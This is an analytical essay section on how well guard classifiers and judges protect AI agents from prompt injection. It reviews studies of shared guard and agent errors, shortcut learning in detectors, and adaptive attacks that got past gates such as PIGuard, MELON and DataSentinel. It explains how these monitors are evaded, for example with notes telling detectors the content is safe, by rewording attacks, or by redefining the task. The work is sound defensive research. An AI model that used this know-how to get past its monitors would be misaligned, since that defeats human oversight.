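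People who make this argument often merge three claims: that hostile text can give the guard instructions, that the guard and the agent fail on the same inputs, and that nobody can put an upper limit on the guard's error over all possible inputs. Some designs avoid one of these problems but not another, and the evidence for each claim is different.

### Text that addresses the guard

Willison's essay quotes an attack that included a separate message asking any injection detector to report that nothing was wrong. Such a message can work as intended only on a guard that follows instructions. Biswas tested the idea on about 210 malicious inputs by adding a note that told the checker the content was safe. The share of attacks that a language-model judge missed rose from 71% to 81%, but the share missed by Meta's classifier fell from 56% to 4%, and by Protect AI's from 68% to 19%. The classifiers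 react to wording that is common in attacks, and the note added more of it.

The argument therefore mostly doesn't apply to small classifiers, though this is because of their limitations. It does apply to judges that read the content, but the effect on this judge was moderate. Attacks written for other targets may not disrupt a judge at all. *SoK* (2025), an evaluation of guardrails, ran 203 stock injections from a public dataset against guards built on language models and found that none disrupted the guards' basic operation. DataSentinel even depends on hostile text being able to instruct the guard, since it detects an injection when the detector fails to return its secret key.

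A common reply is to keep hostile text away from the guard so that the text cannot instruct it, as Anthropic does with Claude Code's transcript classifier. But a hijacked agent may still get past the classifier, because the agent writes the tool calls that the classifier judges. The classifier also misses some overeager actions when no attacker is involved.

Willison raised a harder case in August 2026, in response to Anthropic's decision to make auto mode the default. In this case, a project's instructions for running its tests include fetching a malicious helper package. The agent proposes a set-up command that looks routine, and the guard detects nothing suspicious in it, because neither model has information about what the package does. This can happen without anyone addressing the guard or exploiting a flaw in its training.

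### When the guard and the agent fail together

An attack on a guarded agent succeeds only if both the gate and the agent fail on it:

P(both fail) = P(agent falls for it) × P(gate misses it, given that the agent falls for it)

Suppose the agent would fall for 100 of every 1,000 attacks, and the gate misses 50 of the 1,000. If the failures are independent, the gate misses 5% of the attacks that fool the agent, so both fail on 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%, of all attacks. If the gate has the same overall miss rate but misses half of the attacks that fool the agent, both fail on 0.10 × 0.50, or 5%. This is the worst case for these two error rates, because every attack the gate misses also fools the agent. The gate still blocks 950 attacks, but 900 of them would have failed anyway, so it only reduces the number that succeed from 100 to 50.

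The two calculations can be combined, assuming again that repeated attempts are independent:

| | Success in one attempt | At least one success in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 10% | 88% |
| Gate fails on the same attacks as the agent | 5% | 64% |
| Gate fails independently of the agent | 0.5% | 10% |

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the same pair of error rates as an example and give a formula for everything in between. If p and q are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors, then

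P(both fail) = pq + ρ × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

With ρ = 0 this is the independent case. Here the worst case corresponds to a ρ of about 0.69.

Assuming that the guard and the agent fail independently is unreasonable when they are the same model, when they learned from much the same data, or when both lack the same fact, such as a supplier's real account number. The assumption is least reasonable when an attacker has tried many texts and kept those that get past both, because both models then fail on the same texts even if their errors on ordinary data are unrelated.

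On ordinary data, language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies made them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, which is a reason to doubt that better models will be better at checking each other.

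These studies compare models doing the same task, but a guard labels a text while an agent acts on it. To measure how often guard and agent fail on the same attacks, Biswas ran 210 injections against two small language models with no other defence. The attacks worked 38–44% of the time when the two larger classifiers had missed them and 37–46% when the classifiers had caught them, so the failures were close to independent on this fixed collection. The classifiers still missed so many attacks that 53–68% of the working ones got through. In a further test, attacks reworded to get past the classifiers worked only 15–20% of the time, down from 39%, so rewording an attack to evade the guard can make it worse at steering the agent. Small classifiers are also quite unlike the models they protect, and a judge that resembles the agent might share more of its failures.

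### Does a different kind of guard help?

A guard with different training, which developers often propose in reply, may still make some of the same errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models from five families. They had pairs of models judge whether the same claims were true, and used a probe to read each model's judgement from its activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

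The small benefit follows from the formula. If the gate and agent in the example had a correlation of 0.36, they would fail together on 2.9% of attacks. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 would reduce this to 2.2%, while halving the gate's miss rate instead would reduce it to 1.9%. At least with numbers like these, a developer would probably benefit more from a more accurate guard than from one whose failures are less correlated with the agent's.

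A larger difference in design may not help much either. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared ordinary language-model judges with two "decision models", which return only probabilities over a fixed set of answers and write no reasoning. The language-model judges repeated 96% of one decision model's most confident errors and 87% of the other's. If the errors had been independent, they would have repeated about half. The task was to grade essays, conversations and other answers against human ratings, with no attacker involved. Some of the shared error may come from conventions that the human raters never wrote down.

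Biswas found that all three classifiers and the language-model judge did worst on actual injections that change the form of the agent's output without using harmful wording, such as by making the agent answer in another language. The classifiers missed 69–97% of these attacks and the judge missed 81%. But the judge still ranked them well above harmless documents, with an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.42–0.62 for the classifiers. A better threshold would therefore fix the judge but not the classifiers, so the difference in design did matter.

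A more promising way to avoid shared failures is to look for signs that the agent has already been fooled. *AgentShield* (2026) uses decoys, such as fake tools, to expose an agent that has started following an attacker. It flagged only 26–37% of all attack attempts, but 91–100% of those that commercial models obeyed. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 129 of 512 attacks worked and the detector missed 12 of them, a joint failure rate of 2.3%. If the detector's misses had been independent of the agent's failures, the rate would have been between 16% and 19%. The detector raised no false alarms in 485 normal runs. MELON similarly checks the agent's behaviour, by comparing what it does with and without the user's request. Neither method needs to detect injections that the agent ignores.

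### Why nobody can bound the error

If a gate catches all of 1,000 attacks drawn at random from a collection, we can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 0.3% of the attacks in that collection. This estimate doesn't apply to an attacker who deliberately writes something new. David C makes the same point about lists of forbidden phrases, which fail because an attack can be reworded in infinitely many ways.

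When Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026, Willison was unconvinced by protections that rely on AI because they are "non-deterministic by nature". But a small classifier gives the same text the same score every time, and its error over all possible texts is still unknown, so randomness isn't really the problem.

Two theoretical papers try to turn this worry into proofs. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, ask for a modest guarantee: decisions about permissions may depend on what an untrusted text means, but not on how somebody has encoded that meaning. They argue that no model can guarantee this if it processes trusted and untrusted text through the same internal representations. In the first step, an ideal observer tries to tell from those representations whether a passage came from a trusted source.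 If both sources are equally common, the observer's error rate is

½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text look identical inside the model and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, even the best possible observer is wrong 5% of the time. The second step is that untrusted text enters the computation behind the model's decisions through attention, the mechanism that combines information from different positions in the text. The third is that a finite amount of training cannot check the infinitely many encodings of the same meaning.

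The first step partly assumes, rather than shows, that trusted and untrusted text overlap deep inside the model, although the role-confusion experiments by Ye and colleagues make that plausible. The theorem also rules out only a guarantee, so a guard could still fail as rarely as once in a million attempts.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that some models cannot be protected by a filter that runs much faster than they do. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a fixed, long computation to solve. If a harmful request is hidden in such a puzzle, a model with enough time can solve it and comply, but the filter lacks the time and cannot tell the prompt from an innocent one. The proof assumes that such puzzles exist and requires the filter to let innocent prompts through, since it could otherwise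 stop every harmful prompt by blocking everything. It shows only that such models exist, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the one they construct may behave in a contrived way. They also study misuse by the person writing the prompt, not hostile text in somebody else's document. The result is most relevant to small classifiers that guard large agents, and less so to auto mode, whose guard is itself a large model.

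Pant and colleagues list designs that their theorem doesn't cover: separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, attention masks that keep untrusted text out of permission decisions, and policy engines outside the model. A guard model is also outside the agent, but the theorem applies to it if it reads its own instructions and the hostile text together. The theorem doesn't apply to a few lines of code that compare a payee's account number with the firm's register, because anyone can work out what the code will do with every possible number. A learned gate can also be exempt if it can receive so few different inputs that somebody can test them all. Willison made a similar exception for applications that accept only a controlled subset of language.

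### The value of an imperfect gate

Anthropic answers that a classifier "doesn't need to be flawless to be valuable". Willison had already accepted in 2022 that a 95% effective defence might be good enough for some applications. The table partly supports them. If a fraudster sends one email to each of 1,000 firms like the one in the example, the gate prevents losses at 95 of them when failures are independent, and at 50 in the worst case. But if the fraudster makes 20 attempts on a single firm, the worst-case gate lowers the chance of a loss only from 88% to 64%. That remaining risk may be acceptable if an attack can only spoil a summary, but not if it can take money from the firm's bank account.

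David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without those privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that the risk from a language model will remain, so developers should reduce both the chance of an attack and the damage it can do. David C also warns against products that claim to stop prompt injection. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may not be suitable for it. OpenAI draws a similar lesson from customer service, where a company expects callers to deceive its staff sometimes and so limits the refunds any one employee can give.

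By August 2026 Willison accepted that auto mode was better than asking people to approve every action, but he still preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. The two approaches can conflict, because a firm that trusts its gate may give the agent more power. Suppose the firm in the example had capped payments at £1,000. Without a gate, each attack costs it at most £100 on average. If it then installs the gate and raises the cap to £20,000, each attack still costs up to £100 on average when failures are independent, and up to £1,000 when the gate and the agent fail together.

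## Tests on fixed collections of attacks

Most published error rates for gates come from running a guard model on texts already labeled "attack" or "harmless". The developer sets some of these texts aside as a test set, trains the guard on the rest, and measures its accuracy, which is the share of the test set it labels correctly. In cross-validation, the developer repeats this process, often five times, setting aside a different part of the texts each time.

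Many papers instead report AUC, which does not depend on a threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text. Suppose two attacks score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless texts score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The attack scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Guards do very well on such tests. According to *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026), the developers of released detectors report near-perfect accuracy on their own evaluation sets. But the training and test texts usually come from the same sources, and a new source can change the result sharply. *GuardNet* (2026) describes an early detector that did well on data like its training data but had an F1 score of only 0.46 on a dataset its developers had kept out of training. (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the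 share of alarms that are real, and 1 is perfect.)

### Holding out a whole dataset

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how far the usual test overstates performance. Fomin combined 18 public datasets, which held about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included injections hidden in emails and tool results, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password and requests for harmful content. Fomin trained probes on the activations of four open models and tested them in two ways. In ordinary cross-validation, the training data included examples from every dataset in the test. For leave-one-dataset-out testing, Fomin first merged two datasets that were nearly alike. Each dataset was then used in turn as the test for a probe trained on all the others.

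Cross-validation gave an AUC above 0.99 for all four models. Holding out datasets lowered the AUC by 0.080 to 0.165. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 0.996 to 0.912, so the chance of ranking a harmless text above an attack rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

Results for single datasets varied much more. One dataset consists of real, harmless business emails from the energy company Enron. The Llama probe flagged 0.8% of them when it had trained on other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it had not. Without having trained on InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool results, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in it. The same kind of probe on the smallest model caught none. No developer has trained on the supplier mailbox either, so the results on datasets left out of training are the better guide to it.

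One possible reason for the drop is shortcut learning, in which a classifier relies on something that happens to separate its training examples but has nothing to do with the task. Suppose every attack in a collection came from a contest that formatted entries as emails, and every harmless text was a question typed into a chatbot. A guard could get a perfect score on any test drawn from that collection by flagging anything with a subject line, but it would also flag every message in the supplier mailbox. Six of Fomin's datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text, so anything that identifies one of these datasets also reveals the label. A classifier trained to name a prompt's dataset was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% by chance.

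Fomin also looked for shortcuts among the features that the classifiers relied on. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations into many features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. Such autoencoders existed for two of the four models. For each of the 50 features with the most weight in the classifier, Fomin computed

Retention = the smallest value, over all held-out datasets, of (weight without that dataset) / (weight with every dataset)

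A feature that marks real attacks should keep most of its weight whichever dataset is left out. One feature kept only 3% of its weight when a single dataset was left out. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if it kept 50% or less. By that definition, 28% of the top features were shortcuts for Llama and 44% for Gemma 3 27B. These shares depend heavily on the cut-off. For Llama, a cut-off of 30% gives 14%, and a cut-off of 70% gives 56%.

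Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the drop in AUC. Removing Llama's 14 shortcut features barely changed the score, because other features compensated. Removing the 16 activation directions that best identified the datasets lowered held-out accuracy by 1.75 points, while removing random directions had almost no effect. The signals that identify a dataset therefore seem to overlap with those that identify an attack, so a developer cannot simply delete them. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and the best gained 0.7 points.

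A threshold can also be wrong for data from a new source, since the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across held-out datasets. Language-model judges were just as sensitive to how Fomin worded their prompts. With four versions of its prompt, one judge caught between 11% and 93% of the injections hidden in outside content. With the version that caught 93%, it also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one benchmark.

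Released detectors show a similar pattern. *Passing the Test You Trained On* compares 15 of them at thresholds that flag 1% of harmless items. PIGuard had the highest detection rate on BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code with planted instructions, catching 95.1% of attacks. It caught 2.1% of attacks in tool results from AgentDojo, which simulates banking, office, Slack and travel applications. PIGuard's training data contained 1,116 complete BIPIA examples, but none of the attacks used in the test.

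The difference came from whether the whole input resembled the detector's training inputs, not whether the detector had seen the particular attack. PIGuard had also trained on 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but as short prompts. When the attacks appeared inside tool results, it caught 52.1% of those it had seen and 55.8% of those it had not. A detector from Horizon-Labs, trained on documents and tool results with planted instructions, caught 82.2% of the AgentDojo attacks but only 37.7% of those in BIPIA. The audit found no overlap between its training data and AgentDojo.

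False alarms were more predictable. Detectors that raised many on AgentDojo usually raised many on a second agent benchmark too, but false alarms on ordinary prose did not predict false alarms on agent benchmarks. Protect AI's second detector flagged 1.2% of business emails but 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless tool results, enough to stop 69.1% of the tasks. PIGuard gave the highest possible score to a banking tool's message that a password had been updated.

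### Position, length and formatting

Holding out a dataset cannot expose a shortcut that all the datasets share. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) give an example from a web agent that reads screenshots in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*. Their probe had an AUC of 0.998 at detecting steps with a malicious banner on the screen. But on 20 test cases, it showed no clear ability to tell a malicious banner from gibberish of the same length. For injections in text, a classifier scored perfectly using only four numbers, such as the length of the prompt, and no information from the model. One of those numbers was the difference in length from the clean version, which a deployed gate would not have.

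Kale and Vishwanath extended this work to six text agents in AgentDojo. In the usual evaluation, the positive examples are moments when the agent has just read an injection, and the negative examples are other moments in the same attacked runs. AgentDojo's injections arrive at predictable moments and usually make the tool's output longer. A baseline that used only seven numbers, four for position in the conversation and three for text lengths, reached an AUC of 0.96–0.98 in applications it had trained on and 0.91–0.96 in new ones. Position alone gave 0.80–0.86. The probes reached 0.97–1.00.

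To separate the injection from its setting, Kale and Vishwanath built matched cases for the same moment of the same task. When the agent opens a bill, for example, the "clean twin" is the bill with no injection, and the "look-alike" is the bill with a harmless notice in the formatting that the attack uses. They also tested the attacker's request as plain text. A good probe would flag only the attacks. They then added clean twins and look-alikes to the training data as harmless examples, and plain-text attacks as malicious ones. The table gives medians over the six models:

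| Share flagged | Known applications: usual training | Known applications: matched training | New applications: usual training | New applications: matched training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins (harmless) | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Look-alikes (harmless) | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Plain-text attacks | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |
| Attacks that the agent obeyed | 79% | 95% | 80% | 82% |

The first three rows use the default threshold of 0.5. The last row uses a threshold that flags 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications. Much of its improvement on known applications came from a different type of classifier, which caught 91% even with the usual training data. False alarms fell mainly because of the added examples.

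With the shortcut removed, the probe caught only 58% of plain-text attacks in new applications, instead of 95%. The threshold explains part of this drop, because the new probe still ranked these attacks above their clean twins more reliably than the old one did. But when Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold using the new application's own traffic, the old probe caught 87% of the attacks that the agent obeyed and the new one caught 74%. A strict threshold is already higher than the scores of most clean twins, so the shortcut does less harm at that setting.

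At the default threshold, the shortcut leads to many more second checks. If 1% of tool outputs carried an attack, the usual probe would send 315,000 of every million outputs in known applications to a second check, compared with 74,000 for the new one. At one second per check, this would take about 88 hours for the usual probe and 21 hours for the new one.

### StepGuard, a recent trained guard

Tests on fixed collections of attacks score a guard's labels without running an agent behind it. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) scored their guard's labels and also tested it with a running agent. StepGuard is a language model with 4 billion parameters that judges each tool call before the agent makes it, based on the user's request, the history of the run and the call itself. Its 7,000 synthetic training examples include pairs of runs that are identical up to a risky step and then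 diverge, which should make it harder for the guard to rely on the setting.

StepGuard's average accuracy was 84.8% on single actions and 83.0% on complete runs, compared with 81.3% and 83.0% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4. Scores on individual benchmarks ranged from 71.2% to 95.7%, with the highest on actions taken from AgentDojo.

When StepGuard checked an agent's actions in AgentDojo, the success rate of attacks fell from 25.1% to 1.2%, and the agent still completed about 90% of its ordinary tasks. In AgentDyn, which has longer and less predictable tasks, the attack success rate fell from 21.2% to 9.3%, and task completion fell from 73.3% to 66.7%. Zheng and colleagues also tested three other guards, and the four ranked in the same order on the fixed AgentDojo actions as they did when protecting agents in either environment. Scores on the fixed actions could therefore be used to rank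 the guards, but not to estimate how many attacks would succeed in AgentDyn.

The ranking did not hold on AgentHarm, where the users themselves make harmful requests. ShieldAgent had the lowest accuracy of the four guards on the fixed version but allowed the least harm in the live one. It did so by blocking so much that the agent completed only 18.7% of harmless tasks, compared with 70.9% without a guard.

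Zheng and colleagues also examined all 575 of StepGuard's errors on the fixed tests. The 307 false alarms included 134 harmless uses of sensitive tools, and the 268 misses included 44 injections recognisable only from context. In one miss, a user asked the agent to find some code and submit it as a named student's coursework. StepGuard labelled the run safe, and its output reported no injection, data leak or unauthorised system action. The case involved no untrusted content, but it shows that the guard had learned to recognise technical harms better than breaches of an institution's rules.

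### Defences that seemed to make agents easier to hijack

*Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested six simple defences in 576 attack scenarios from AgentDojo's banking application. Without a defence, attackers hijacked an agent running on Qwen 3 14B, an older open model, in 81.9% of scenarios. All six defences raised that rate. The only two that were gates, a keyword filter and a language-model judge, raised it to 86.5% and 83.9%. The other four changed the text the agent read, for example by adding a warning or marking the untrusted parts. Marking produced the highest rate, 88.7%.

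The number of hijacked scenarios rose from 472 to 498 with the filter and to 483 with the judge. Chance could easily explain the 11 extra hijacks with the judge, and the 26 with the filter are borderline. Two other models followed at least 97% of the attacks with no defence, so there was almost no room for a gate to increase hijacks. The paper does not explain how the gates worked or what they did after flagging something, so it is unclear how either could have helped an attacker. The evidence is stronger that neither gate protected these models.

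The same study recommends probes, which caught at least 85% of hijacked runs while flagging 5% of normal ones. But the probes were trained and tested on runs from the same banking application, so shortcuts like those Kale and Vishwanath found could explain part of that success.

### When attacks are rare

Test collections are often about half attacks, but in ordinary use attacks may be very rare. Suppose that a million items contain 10 injections, and that a gate catches 90% of injections and flags 0.5% of harmless items. Then:

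- True alarms = 10 × 0.90 = 9
- False alarms = 999,990 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000

Only 9 of about 5,009 alarms are real, or one in 557. On a test set that was half attacks, 99.4% of the same gate's alarms would be real. In general, if π is the share of items that are attacks, r the share of attacks caught and f the false positive rate, then

Share of alarms that are real = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

When π is very small, this share depends mostly on how π compares with f. For half the alarms in the example to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 9 in a million. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, a developer would need to run the gate on roughly 330,000 harmless items with no false alarms. The two agent benchmarks in *Passing the Test You Trained On* supplied 339 and 1,533 clean tool results. A detector with no false alarms on the larger set could still have a false positive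 rate of up to about 0.2%.

Ten in a million is an invented figure. Kale and Vishwanath assumed 1%, which they say is higher than estimates for web pages but close to one estimate for résumés. At 1%, the same gate would raise 9,000 true alarms and 4,950 false ones, so about 65% of its alarms would be real.

The harm from false alarms also depends on what the gate does next. If each of the 5,009 alarms triggers an automatic check that takes one second, the checks take less than an hour and a half. If a person takes two minutes to review each alarm, the reviews take 167 hours and find nine of the ten injections, because the gate let the tenth through. If any flag stops the agent, the chance of a false alarm stopping a task grows with each tool result. With 20 harmless tool results per task and a false positive rate of 0.5%, about 9.5% of harmless tasks would fail.

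### Regressions, costs and known attacks

A fixed collection works well for comparing versions of a gate because the items stay the same. When Zheng and colleagues repeated StepGuard's tests on single actions three times, the standard deviation of its scores stayed below 0.6 points, so a drop of several points after an update would probably be a regression. Such tests can also confirm that a gate still catches known attacks and measure how much time it takes. In AgentDojo, StepGuard took 0.6 seconds per check, or about 7% of the total time per task.

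Fixed tests can also give a fair estimate of a gate's false positive rate if the harmless items come from the setting where the gate will be used. A firm could run a gate on last year's supplier emails and expect a similar rate this year, since honest suppliers have no reason to change how they write in response to the gate.

Attackers have a reason to design attacks that evade a gate, so *Passing the Test You Trained On* treats its own detection rates as upper limits. Fomin warns that a probe can do well on held-out datasets and still miss attacks designed to evade it. To estimate how many attacks a determined attacker could get past a gate, testers need to keep changing their attacks in response to what it blocks.

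## Tests in which the attacker adapts to the gate

A test on a fixed collection of attacks measures a gate's average error, the share of those attacks that it misses. But an attacker needs only one text that works and can discard any number that fail. Security researchers therefore consider the worst case, asking whether an attacker can find any text that gets past the gate and makes the agent act on it.

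### Average error and worst case

Suppose that testers choose four things an attacker might want, such as changing a payee or copying a file, and write 1,000 versions of the attack for each. For three of the four goals, exactly one version works. For the fourth, none does. Then:

- Average success = working versions / all versions = 3/4,000, or 0.075%
- Worst-case success = goals with at least one working version / all goals = 3/4, or 75%

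Both figures describe the same gate in front of the same agent. Nobody can try every possible text, so a real test gives only a lower limit on worst-case attack success. A search that finds no successful attack may have been too short. Nasr and colleagues conclude that, at best, a test fails to show that a defence is broken.

The rule that defenders should assume the attacker knows their design goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military ciphers in 1883. Designs leak, and a firm can replace a stolen password much more easily than a whole system. Many gates' designs are not even secret. Protect AI and Meta offer their classifiers for download, so an attacker can test attacks on a private copy before sending the first email.

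Researchers learned to adapt their attacks to the defence being tested when they worked on image classifiers, where defences presented at leading conferences kept failing against variants of simple, known attacks. Nasr and colleagues argue that testing has since become less rigorous in work on language models. Most developers test against lists of old attacks, or run a standard attack program with little computing power and without adapting it to the defence.

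### Six gates and a determined attacker

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published attacks on 12 defences. Six were gates: Protect AI's classifier, Meta's classifier, PIGuard, Google's commercial filter Model Armor, DataSentinel and MELON. The other six changed the model's prompt or its training.

The tests of every gate except DataSentinel used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo's workspace, Slack and travel applications. An automated search had up to 800 attempts at each scenario and could learn from earlier attempts. It succeeded if any attempt made the agent carry out the attacker's task. The adaptive rates below are therefore shares of scenarios, not of attack texts. The "known attack" is a standard one that comes with AgentDojo.

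| Gate | Known attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini | Median attempts to first success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 30 | 39% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 26% | 94% | 75% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 22 | 59% |
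| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 46 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 20 | 58% |

Protect AI's row leaves out some tasks because its detector removed the secret the attacker was trying to steal. This may be why its rate with GPT-5 Mini is higher than the rate with no gate.

Prompt Guard and Model Armor barely reduced the success rate of even the known attack. PIGuard and MELON stopped it completely and would have scored perfectly on a fixed test. However, the adaptive search succeeded against each in most scenarios. PIGuard resisted the search best, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks when using it. With Gemini, the gates raised the median number of attempts before the first success from 13 to between 20 and 46, not counting scenarios where the search never succeeded.

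MELON's results differ most from those originally reported. Zhu and colleagues, who designed it, reported average attack success rates of 0.24% with GPT-4o and 1.27% with Llama 3.3 70B, using four fixed ways of presenting the attack. On the same Llama model, Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded in 76% of scenarios when the attacker had no information about MELON, and in 95% when the attacker knew its paper and code.

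Liu and colleagues tested the detector DataSentinel against both fixed and adaptive attacks. It missed at most 7% of the fixed attacks and raised almost no false alarms. Their strongest adaptive attacker had full access to the detector and the application's model, and lacked only the secret key. The detector still missed at most 6% of these attacks, except when both the application's task and the attacker's task were sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative). In that case, it missed 87%.

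The detector missed only 1% of attacks when the application's task was spam detection and the attacker's was sentiment analysis. Nasr and colleagues tested the same pair of tasks and got past the detector every time. The application then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no gate.

Two differences between the tests probably explain much of the gap. While training the detector, Liu and colleagues saved computation by letting their simulated attacker change only a short string between the honest data and the injected instruction. In their final test the attacker could change the whole text, but had only 50 rounds to improve it. Nasr and colleagues trained a language model to attack the gate, and gave it the part of the DataSentinel paper that explains the method. At first the gate stopped every attack, so a shorter test would have made it look secure. Then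 a few attacks partly worked, and the attacking model quickly improved on them.

### What people managed

More than 500 people also took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's steps but did not know whether a defence was in place. The contest and the automated search shared 29 scenarios. Participants collectively succeeded in all 29, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

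Most submissions failed. With MELON in place, at most 2.4% succeeded on any of six models. A firm that looked only at that figure would consider the gate fairly good, even though participants made 69 successful attacks on it, with at least one in every scenario.

The shares of submissions that worked are a poor guide in other ways too. With one version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, 12.8% of submissions worked without a gate and 32.5% worked with Protect AI's detector. The detector probably didn't make attacks easier. Participants differed in skill and chose how often to try. They could also win a prize for the shortest text that worked, so those who had found a working text had a reason to keep submitting variants.

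### Why the attacks got through

Many of the texts that beat the classifiers looked like ordinary business messages, with nothing obviously harmful and no clear attempt to override the user. As in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's test with paired emails, a classifier could not determine from the text alone whether such a message was genuine.

A lower threshold would have caught more of these texts but raised more false alarms. Protect AI's detector and PIGuard already raised too many, and each kept the Gemini agent from completing nearly half of the ordinary tasks it could otherwise complete.

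OpenAI describes the same problem in real-world attacks. It finds that the most effective ones increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation that fraudsters use on people, and that input classifiers do not usually catch them once they are fully developed. In 2025, outside researchers reported one such attack, an email that looked like a follow-up to a work meeting. It succeeded against ChatGPT half the time in tests with one user request.

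DataSentinel and MELON each run a hidden test instead of looking for suspicious wording, and the test works only while the attacker cannot predict it. DataSentinel assumes that an injection will distract its detector from repeating the key. The successful attacks redefined the application's task instead of openly replacing it, and the detector kept repeating the key. MELON runs the agent with and without the user's request, and assumes that an injection will cause the same tool call both times. An attacker who knows roughly what the run without the request looks like needs only a text that has different effects in the two runs. Some texts did so by chance, which is how the search reached 76% without information about MELON's design.

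Zhu and colleagues had already found that MELON can miss attacks that work through what the agent tells the user. Such attacks made up 73% of the 66 that evaded MELON in their tests. The adaptive attacks instead used tool calls, which MELON is supposed to catch.

Combining several detectors did not stop Nasr and colleagues' attacks either, because an attacker can keep trying. Even if the detectors in a vote like Canary's made unrelated errors and the vote missed only 2.8% of attacks, an attacker who kept sending new, unrelated attacks would need an average of about 36 (1/0.028) to get one through, far fewer than the 800 attempts in these tests.

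### Limits of these results

The automated attacker had advantages that a real one might lack. It saw each classifier's confidence score, so it could tell when a failed attempt had come close. Against DataSentinel, it could also see how likely the detector was to repeat the secret key. A fraudster writing to the supplier mailbox might learn only whether the money arrived. But most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 attempts, and the people in the contest succeeded with more limited feedback.

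The rates are also not a fair way to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly tested each defence on the benchmark from its own paper. DataSentinel's benchmark, for example, involves classifying short texts, with no agent or tools. The researchers also skipped AgentDojo's banking application, the one most like the supplier mailbox, because they considered it less realistic.

The models date from 2025, and the newer ones were already harder to attack. The known attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a gate, and the adaptive search did worse against it than against Gemini. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would raise the search's success rate, but they did not test this. The gates account for only part of the lower rates. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios both with no gate and with Prompt Guard.

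Unlike Claude Code's transcript classifier, all six gates expose their guard model to the hostile text. Nasr and colleagues also left out designs that fix the agent's plan before the agent reads untrusted content, because the attack would be bound to fail against them in most of the study's scenarios. Narisetty and colleagues have since proposed an adaptive test for such designs.

Nasr and colleagues still call detectors a useful but limited part of a broader defence. They concede that detectors are fairly easy to deploy and can block unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Average error may be the more relevant measure against such attackers, who don't follow up a failure.

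### Adaptive tests in 2026

Later work answers some of the objections about feedback and benchmarks. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model that had access only to the protected model's outputs, not to detector scores. They compared seven defences, including PIGuard, Prompt Guard and DataSentinel, on the same 13 datasets from *PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing defences on common tasks.

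No defence both resisted the attacks and kept the application useful. Those that kept it useful were easier to beat, and the more resistant ones also blocked much harmless content. The defences protected a small model, Qwen3 4B, which answered questions and processed documents without using tools.

Jinyuan Jia, who helped design DataSentinel, also co-wrote *PISmith*, which supports the criticism. This is the closest thing to a reply from a gate's developers, and none of the other developers appears to have published a rebuttal. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, also gives an example of an adaptive attack against which DataSentinel failed 100% of the time.

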